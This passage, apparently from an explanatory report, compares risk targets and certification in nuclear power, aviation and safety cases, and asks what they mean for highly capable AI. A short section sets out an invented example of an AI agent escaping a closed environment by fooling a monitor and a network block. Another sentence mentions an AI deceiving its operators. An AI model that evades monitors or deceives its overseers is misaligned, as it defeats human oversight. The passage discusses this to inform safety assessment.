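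If both generators fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the crew doesn't restore power in time, the containment, a thick building around the reactor, has a 90% chance of holding in the radioactive material. The event tree therefore has four paths.

| Generators | Power restored in time | Containment | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.04993 |
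| Both fail | Yes | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.000063 |
| Both fail | No | Holds | Core damage | 0.0000063 |
| Both fail | No | Fails early | Core damage and a large release | 0.0000007 |

The last two rows add up to about 7 core-damage accidents in a million years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and many other starting events, and adds up the results.

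Most of the risk in this example comes from the shared cause. An engineer who left it out would underestimate the chance of losing emergency power by a factor of 3.5. The result also depends on how often the crew fails, which is harder to measure than a generator's reliability. If the crew failed 30% of the time instead of 10%, core damage would be three times as frequent.

### The Reactor Safety Study

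The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied two American plants. They estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and thought most melts would do little harm to the public. In a summary for general readers, they compared the risk of being killed by 100 reactors with that of being killed by a meteorite.

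A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in 1978. It urged the NRC to make more use of event trees and fault trees. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged that the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them. It also thought the summary described the study badly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

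Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

American power reactors had run for some 400 to 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the study's rate had been right for all of them, the chance of a core melt by then would have been only about 2%, so the accident counted against the study's estimate of the total risk. But it supported the study's ranking of the dangers, because Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

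### The 1986 safety goals

A presidential commission on the accident urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. In 1980 the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, offered trial goals. One was a large fuel melt no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Another was based on coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. To give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, it also proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

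The NRC held two public workshops, asked for comments and ran a two-year trial before it adopted its final policy in August 1986. The policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The final policy dropped an earlier proposal to give extra weight to large accidents.

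To measure "significant", the commissioners compared a plant with the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile, a plant's accidents should add at most 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Accidents killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the yearly limits are:

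> Prompt death: 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million
>
> Cancer death: 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

The commissioners chose 0.1% by judgement. They thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. They could have defended 1% or 0.01% in much the same way.

The goals also don't depend on how many people live nearby. A plant exactly at the cancer limit would meet the goal whether it caused 0.006 deaths a year among 3,000 neighbours or 0.6 among 300,000.

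### How two simpler figures stand in for the health goals

To calculate a neighbour's risk of death, engineers have to predict the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the behaviour of the plant. The NRC therefore mostly uses two figures that are easier to calculate. Core damage frequency is how often the fuel suffers severe damage. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

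The benchmark for large early releases is one in 100,000 reactor-years. If such a release gives an average person within a mile a 5% chance of prompt death, the yearly risk is 0.00001 × 0.05, which equals the limit of 1 in 2 million. NRC staff estimated the chance at about 3% from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, so a plant at the benchmark would meet the goal by a small margin.

The benchmark for core damage is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a reactor meets the cancer limit if an accident would give the average person within 10 miles less than a 2% chance of later dying of cancer. The staff estimated that chance at about 0.4%, a fifth of the maximum, even with the containment open.

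The NRC took a long time to settle on these figures. Its 1983 trial policy included a figure of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. In 1986 it dropped that figure and promised to pursue reasonable assurance that severe core damage "will not occur at a U.S. nuclear power plant". The figure is hard to reconcile with the promise, because 100 reactors running for 40 years at exactly that rate would have a 33% chance of at least one core melt. In 1990 the commissioners brought the figure back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

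The 1986 policy also suggested a limit of one large release per million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. In 1997, a benchmark of one *early* release per 100,000 reactor-years replaced the limit.

### The limit that is not in the law

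The figure of 1 in 10,000 a year that Tegmark cited is the benchmark for core damage, though people sometimes mistake it for a legal limit. The Atomic Energy Act contains no such number. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001), then the NRC's senior manager, reminded the commissioners that even their own safety goal policy "was not a regulation".

In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). But they meant the goals to guide the regulations as a whole. The NRC still judged separately, case by case, whether a particular plant gave adequate protection, and it presumes that a plant does if it complies with the regulations.

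The benchmark still affects NRC decisions. When an owner uses a risk assessment to justify changing a plant whose risk is above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the change to reduce that risk or leave it unchanged. NRC staff also use the benchmark to decide whether an existing plant needs new safety equipment.

According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down the NRC's rule on such improvements in 1987 because the rule improperly let the agency consider costs. Since then the NRC has weighed costs only for improvements that go beyond "adequate protection", the undefined phrase. Its judgment of what is adequate therefore also determines when an owner may object that a safeguard is too expensive.

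### Comparing the benchmark with experience

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The usual list of core-damage accidents is Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years.

At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, with about a 32% chance of three or more. The three recorded accidents are therefore compatible with the benchmark, but they are too few to confirm it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one accident per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000.

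The result also depends on which accidents are counted. Adding Fermi 1 and two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France brings the total to six, and the chance of six or more accidents at the benchmark rate is under 2%. A defender of the American figure can reply that it was never meant for Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment. American reactors have had one large core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years. The benchmark predicts 0.5 over that period, but one accident is too few to show whether the true rate is higher.

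The record on large releases looks worse. At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.2 large early releases, and the chance of two or more would be under 2%. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released a great deal of radioactive material. But Fukushima may not count as an *early* release, because the authorities had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave before the largest releases, and nobody died promptly of radiation. If only Chernobyl counts, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one large early release, which is 18%.

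The 1986 goals have a serious gap because they cover only deaths. They can leave out the Fukushima accident, which drove about 150,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area of farmland and towns. NRC staff had recognised from Chernobyl that contaminated land could be a major harm to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because their predictions were too uncertain. After Fukushima the commissioners again decided not to treat economic damage as equivalent to a threat to health and safety.

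### Two readings of Fukushima

An earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then hit the plant, whose owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water disabled the emergency generators or the equipment that connected them to the reactors.

Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the imaginary plant's grid connection, disables both generators and keeps the repair crew away. That event alone adds a core-damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is about 140 times the figure from the event tree and ten times the benchmark. An assessment that left out the flood would greatly understate the risk, even if every other detail were correct.

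James Acton and Mark Hibbs blamed the inputs to the calculation. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), they argued that the plant's owner and the Japanese regulator had neglected evidence of large past tsunamis and had fallen short of international practice. The owner's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site. On this reading, a calculation that included a realistic flood would have shown that the plant was dangerous.

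The sociologist John Downer rejected this sort of defence in *Disowning Fukushima*, a 2014 article. He argued that after an accident, experts can nearly always find something unusual about the plant, its owner or its regulator, and they use it to protect the credibility of risk assessment in general. But nobody relying on an assessment before an accident knows which of its assumptions will prove wrong.

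Acton and Hibbs explain the accident better, because nothing was wrong with the arithmetic, but Downer gives better advice about how far to trust a published figure. If owners and regulators sometimes ignore inconvenient evidence, that is one way a reactor can fail, and no event tree includes it. The NRC's advisers had made a related point in 1987. They wrote of the "inevitable incompleteness" of these analyses and noted that the methods mainly covered a plant's design, and much less how well people ran it. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital and that they could not quantify it in the same way.

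### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under a plan to build many more reactors, partly to meet the electricity demand from AI. The legal standard is still adequate protection, which remains undefined.

The first large change had begun earlier, with a 2019 act of Congress. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and offers companies an optional new route to a licence for any type of reactor. Companies that choose this route must propose an overall measure of risk and a target for it. They may use the 1986 health goals but don't have to.

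One member of the public asked the agency for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk, and another asked it to put the health goals into the rule. NRC (2026) rejected both requests, explaining that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a commentary from a think tank that favours nuclear power, criticises this flexibility for creating uncertainty. It predicts that most companies will choose the established benchmarks to avoid trouble. If so, the 1986 figures will remain the standard in practice, and no one will have to justify them.

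One of two further changes the NRC proposed in July 2026 would remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation rules while keeping the limits on doses, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'* that the agency is "not lowering the standard for safety". That is true of the dose limits, but a plant already below them would have less reason to reduce doses further.

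The other proposal would sort the events that can start an accident by frequency. Companies would use pessimistic assumptions to analyse events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and realistic assumptions for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million. They could ignore anything rarer unless another regulation required them to consider it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the approach but suggests also specifying the acceptable consequences for each group. Another difficulty is that the frequencies of rare events add up. If a plant had 200 possible starting events, each expected once in 2 million years, one of them would happen about once in 10,000 years, yet the company could ignore them all.

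The same proposal would give the old benchmarks more legal force. An owner who used risk figures to justify a change to a plant would have to show that the plant's total risk stayed below one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000. This requirement would apply only to certain changes, so it is much narrower than a general limit on every reactor. The NRC expected to issue the final rule in December 2026, according to a post on a forum for nuclear workers (Marlin, 2026, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*).

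The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also warned that the older rules reflect experience with reactors cooled by ordinary water. A new type of reactor could comply with all of them and still lack adequate defence in depth.

### What highly capable AI lacks

That warning applies even more strongly to AI, though several authors, including Dalrymple and colleagues, have taken the nuclear industry as a model for it. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends the industry's self-regulation, on the grounds that one AI company's mistake could harm all the others. American reactor owners faced the same problem after Three Mile Island, and they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies could do this without being able to calculate any risk, but it would be much harder for them to copy the nuclear safety goals, which depend on such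 calculations.

Reactor engineers know roughly how much radioactive material the fuel contains, how much heat it gives off after shutdown and when it will melt. They also have long maintenance records for pumps and valves. But this information does not let them estimate the risk that someone will deliberately cause an accident. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw "no basis for measuring risk" there. A terrorist who uses an AI system to make a weapon, or an AI system that deceives its operators, is more like a saboteur than a faulty pump. The nuclear goals therefore never covered the type of hazard that causes most concern about highly capable AI.

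A reactor also has a manageable list of accident sequences, though Fukushima showed that people can leave important ones out. In 2025 Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues tried to provide something similar for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors using their method work through a system's capabilities and other features, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the reasons for their estimates so that other people can see and challenge the assumptions. But many of the probabilities have to come from judgement, and an assessor cannot trace the consequences of an ability that nobody knows the system has.

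Safeguards can also fail together because of a shared cause. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 100 of an AI agent's attempts to escape from a closed environment, and a network block fails to stop 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But an agent clever enough to fool the monitor may be clever enough to get round the block as well. If it gets round the block in half the cases where it fools the monitor, 1 attempt in 200 succeeds, which is 50 times as many. Engineers can estimate how often diesel generators fail together from decades of failures, but they have no comparable record for a new AI model.

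A limit for AI can also be based on ordinary risk. Applying the NRC's 0.1% rule to an accident that would kill everyone gives a yearly limit of 1 in 2 million. Few people live near more than one or two nuclear plants, but everyone would be exposed to every AI system that could cause such an accident, so the limit would have to cover all of them together. With 50 systems, an equal share for each would be 1 in 100 million. This target is definite and easy to calculate, but people may think it too strict or too lax, and nobody knows how to show that a system meets it.

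Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung came to a similar view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They want companies to state how much risk would be too much, because that is the principled way to set a limit. But they doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks reliably, so they advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

Risk assessment could still help AI developers as Lewis's group recommended in 1978, when it found the trees useful despite distrusting the totals. In the escape example, a monitor that missed half as many attempts would halve the number of escapes, while making the network block fail independently of the monitor would cut escapes by a factor of 50. The figures are invented, but a developer can learn from the tree that adding a safeguard with different weaknesses may help more than improving the one it already has.

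## Why the safety target for airliners cannot be confirmed by testing

Nuclear reactors have run for too few years to confirm that they meet the benchmark for core damage. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a common type eventually builds up a record that shows how safe it is. But regulators have to approve a new type before it carries passengers, and their target for its most dangerous failures is so strict that no test programme could confirm the plane meets it.

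### Where one in a billion comes from

American rules require any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains both phrases in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the plane, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all planes of that type. The numerical limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

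British regulators derived the number in the 1960s, while they were writing rules for Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

1. They took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about 1 per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents, so systems should cause fewer than 1 in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard on a plane was impractical. They therefore assumed that a plane has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the risk.

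> 0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or 1 in a billion

The first two figures were rough estimates, and the European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. The FAA has kept the result because planes designed with it have proved acceptably safe. A plane with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the risk the British intended.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring. But if all 100 of a plane's failure conditions were at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures.

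Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. An industry standard called DO-178C also requires developers to work more rigorously on software that could cause more severe failures.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Most often allowed, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
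| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | A |

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one part could fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

### How long a test would take

The reasoning that required about 30,000 clean test payments from the payments agent also works for flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). For a confidence of *C*, setting this equal to 1 − *C* gives

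> t = −ln(1 − C) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. One plane flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 planes would need about 340. If the system failed once during testing, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

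A feasible test supports a much weaker claim. Five planes flying continuously for a year would log about 44,000 hours, more than manufacturers normally fly before certification. If nothing failed, the result would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 15,000 hours, a limit nearly 70,000 times the target rate.

For hardware, engineers can get round this by multiplying the failure probabilities of backup computers. If each of three computers breaks down once in 1,000 hours, the chance of all three breaking down in the same hour is 1 in a billion, and testing the figure for one computer takes only about 3,000 hours. This works if the computers fail independently, which is a reasonable assumption about worn-out chips in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Software, by contrast, fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and three computers that run the same program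 contain the same mistakes.

### Two papers on software

In 1993, two papers examined possible ways around this problem for software and found that none was good enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered extrapolating from the record of debugging. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so a program's failure rate falls fairly regularly as programmers fix them. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

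They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never meet can make mistakes on the same ones.

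More experiments of this kind would not show whether versions of a flight computer's software fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, testers could easily run the versions for a century without seeing a joint failure.

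Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would need to observe a billion hours without a failure. A developer's good record adds only limited confidence. If a company's methods have produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten, a similar calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next one won't be ultra-reliable.

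Software might be that reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. They recommend designing systems so that safety doesn't depend on such reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the argument still held, although computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Simulated tests leave doubt about the simulation itself and about whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software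 reliability in at least one meaningful case, so a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### What regulators accept instead

Manufacturers list a plane's failure conditions, classify each by its effects, and draw fault trees like those for reactors. They also look for events that could defeat several safeguards at once, such as a burst tyre that cuts two hydraulic lines. The FAA treats the calculated failure rates as a supplement to engineering judgement. A rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

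This analysis usually includes no failure rate for software. Software developers instead follow DO-178C, a standard published by an American industry body in 2011. They write detailed requirements, trace the code to them, and test it against them. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26. Testers of level A software must show, among other things, that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the engines may reverse their thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers have to show that the engines won't reverse thrust if either condition is missing.

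Littlewood and Strigini criticized an earlier version of the standard, saying that regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot prove that anyone has achieved it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". Defenders of the standard have since replied that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. That is fair, but it does not show that the required practices are good enough. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence of how well such practices work. A level A approval is good evidence that people worked carefully, but nobody knows what failure rate that care produces.

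The FAA also sets standards for individual parts and approves the factories that make them. Ball had these rules in mind when he said that regulators do not ask companies to prove a negative, although the "extremely improbable" standard comes close to requiring that. Manufacturers can use the service record of similar equipment as evidence, which gives them a reason to change designs slowly.

### Downer's explanation of why airliners are safe

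Airliners very rarely crash because of a technical failure. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer, the sociologist who criticised the defence of risk assessment after Fukushima, infers from this record that airliners' critical systems go more than a billion hours between failures. The predictions have therefore come true, even though the methods behind them seem unable to support them. Downer set out to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

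He starts from the fact that every test leaves something out. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Such doubts matter little to someone who wants a system that works 99.99% of the time. But with each extra nine, engineers have to foresee events ten times rarer, and the chance grows that they have missed something important.

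Downer argues that experience in service makes up for what tests cannot show. Thousands of nearly identical planes fly for most of the day, so rare faults eventually appear. The industry investigates them at great expense and corrects the design. After Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of openings in the cabin. Pressure tests had missed this weakness, and later planes had rounded windows. Such corrections remain useful because new designs differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers put computerised flight controls and new composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

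On this account, the calculations for a new airliner prove accurate mainly because the plane closely resembles others that already work, so the calculations alone do not establish that it is safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer concludes that the practices that made jetliners safe are hard to transfer, and that people should doubt experts' claims that other technologies are ultra-reliable.

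Concorde is Downer's main test case because its wings, materials and speed differed from those of standard jetliners. It made only about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, which he says makes it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. A single crash is weak evidence, but if Concorde's true rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of even one in 50,000 would have been about 5%. The one-in-a-billion rule, which regulators devised for Concorde, has therefore worked much better for planes with more conventional designs.

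One reply is that certification may make planes safer even if it cannot measure how safe they are. Fault trees make engineers look for weak points before anyone dies. The rule against single failures improves a design without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Certification also requires manufacturers to take service experience into account, which helps preserve the learning Downer describes. Downer agrees that rigorous analysis and oversight are vital, and says only that they stop being useful long before failure rates get as low as one in a billion. A weaker reply, which he attributes to the historian Edward Constant, is that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers say about the limits of tests, which is true but does not help much with a target of one in a billion.

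Downer's theory also needs a clear test of what counts as a small change. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers considered the move to composite materials radical, but Downer classes it as cautious because the military had used them first. If every successful innovation is classed as small after the fact, no evidence could count against the theory.

### How one assumption about pilots carried the 737 MAX

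The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of a plane that had entered service in 1968. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reading suggested the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving, recognise a familiar emergency and correct it within about four seconds. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to do this, an unwanted activation would have counted as catastrophic, and the rule against single failures would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. Under the "major" classification, that rule did not apply, and the permitted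 rate of unwanted activations was 10,000 times as high.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests moved the tail without simulating a broken sensor. A broken sensor would also have shaken the pilots' control columns and set off false warnings about speed and altitude. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

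On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). In both crashes, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS, and the crew could not overcome it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024).

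The same thing had happened on the first plane the day before it crashed, but that crew regained control with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. That makes three unwanted activations in very roughly a million flight hours, and the limit for a "major" failure would have allowed ten. The sensors were therefore reliable enough for the class Boeing had chosen, and the mistake was the choice of class. Stricter testing under DO-178C would probably not have revealed that mistake, because the software met its requirements.

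After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Its analysts estimated that without the fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

Regulators grounded the planes for 21 months after the second crash, according to *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023). MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column, and they have to train for it in a simulator.

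The FAA had delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, describes how regulators with limited resources and expertise can come to rely on the industry they oversee. Congress tightened the certification process in 2020. FAA guidance now tells manufacturers to document the pilot response times they assume, and to check with pilots and other specialists that crews will recognise a warning and can act in time. But the guidance still says that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning looks recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may treat the crew as certain to succeed. A reactor analyst would include a failure rate for the crew, even a rough one, and could then see how much the result depended on it.

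Downer blames the crashes on avoidable design mistakes and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He also points out that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a "light modification" to an existing plane. That is a serious weakness in relying on stable designs. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present the changes as small. The 737's long record then lent credibility to software that had almost no record of its own.

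### Certifying machine learning

DO-178C works poorly for machine learning. If a neural network learns to recognise runways from photographs, nobody can trace any of its learned numbers to a written requirement. Testing every line of its code reveals little, because nearly the same lines run whether it sees a runway or a motorway.

Regulators have begun with the easier cases. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished AI that finishes learning before it flies from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposed to start with low-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. An industry committee has been working since 2019 on a development standard that would do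 for machine learning some of what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

Downer's account supports starting with fixed networks, because regulators then assess the same network that flies, and its service record remains relevant. The most capable general-purpose AI models are much less stable in this way. Companies replace them within months, and each new training run can change what a model can do and how it fails. A correction that works on one model may not work on its successor. Users also give the same model new tools and tasks, which its earlier record may not cover.

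AI can build up experience much faster than aircraft can. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day without a failure would need only three days to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below one in a billion. But somebody would have to notice every failure, and subtly harmful advice, unlike a plane crash, may never come to light. The questions would also have to resemble the situations that matter most. Three days of questions about recipes and homework would be poor evidence about a model that controls a power grid. And as with the economic adviser, a clean record would not show whether the AI was honest or just good at deceiving people.

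Airlines also learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people, after which the industry could still ground the planes and correct the design. Developers could copy part of this approach by gaining experience with new models on work where mistakes do little harm, and using only older, unchanged models for dangerous work. That would be expensive for a company whose competitors used their newest models for everything, and it would not help with a failure that nobody could recover from.

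## How the Nimrod aircraft's safety case missed the danger

Airliner certification depends heavily on detailed rules about what manufacturers must test and document. British regulators of nuclear plants, railways and military equipment rely more on safety cases, in which the organisation responsible for a system argues that it is acceptably safe. A safety case lets them judge an unusual system that has no suitable rules, but they then depend on the quality of the argument. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died.

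### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim about the system. It divides this claim into sub-claims narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the sub-claims and evidence to the claim. The safety case also states the context, meaning the use and surroundings for which the claim holds.

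The vendor of the payments agent could write a safety case for its claim that the company's unrecovered losses in 2027 will almost certainly stay below £500,000. The context would be version 3 of the agent, domestic invoices and the bank's payment limit. One sub-claim might be that no payment can exceed £50,000, with the bank's test results as evidence. Another might be that the clerk catches nearly all false payees, with evidence from a trial that mixed fake payees with real ones. The argument would be that at least 11 bad payments would have to get through for the company to lose more than £500,000.

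Writing this down exposes a gap. The agent pays about 800 invoices each working day, so 11 bad payments could go out in one morning. The vendor needs another sub-claim, that somebody would notice before the eleventh bad payment, and it has no evidence for that yet. A reader could easily miss this gap among many test results.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. According to Feakins and colleagues, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation, by 2014.

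Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, though *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the 1950s. Their use spread after major accidents. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough. Regulations of 1992 made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations, and the Ministry of Defence required them for military aircraft from September 2002.

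### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out in the lower fuselage of Nimrod XV230 after it had refuelled in the air over Helmand province. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the plane had no automatic fire suppression. The plane exploded in mid-air.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees. Designers had created this danger in stages, fitting the first hot-air pipe in about 1969, adding another in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another of the planes, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

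### Who wrote the safety case and who approved it

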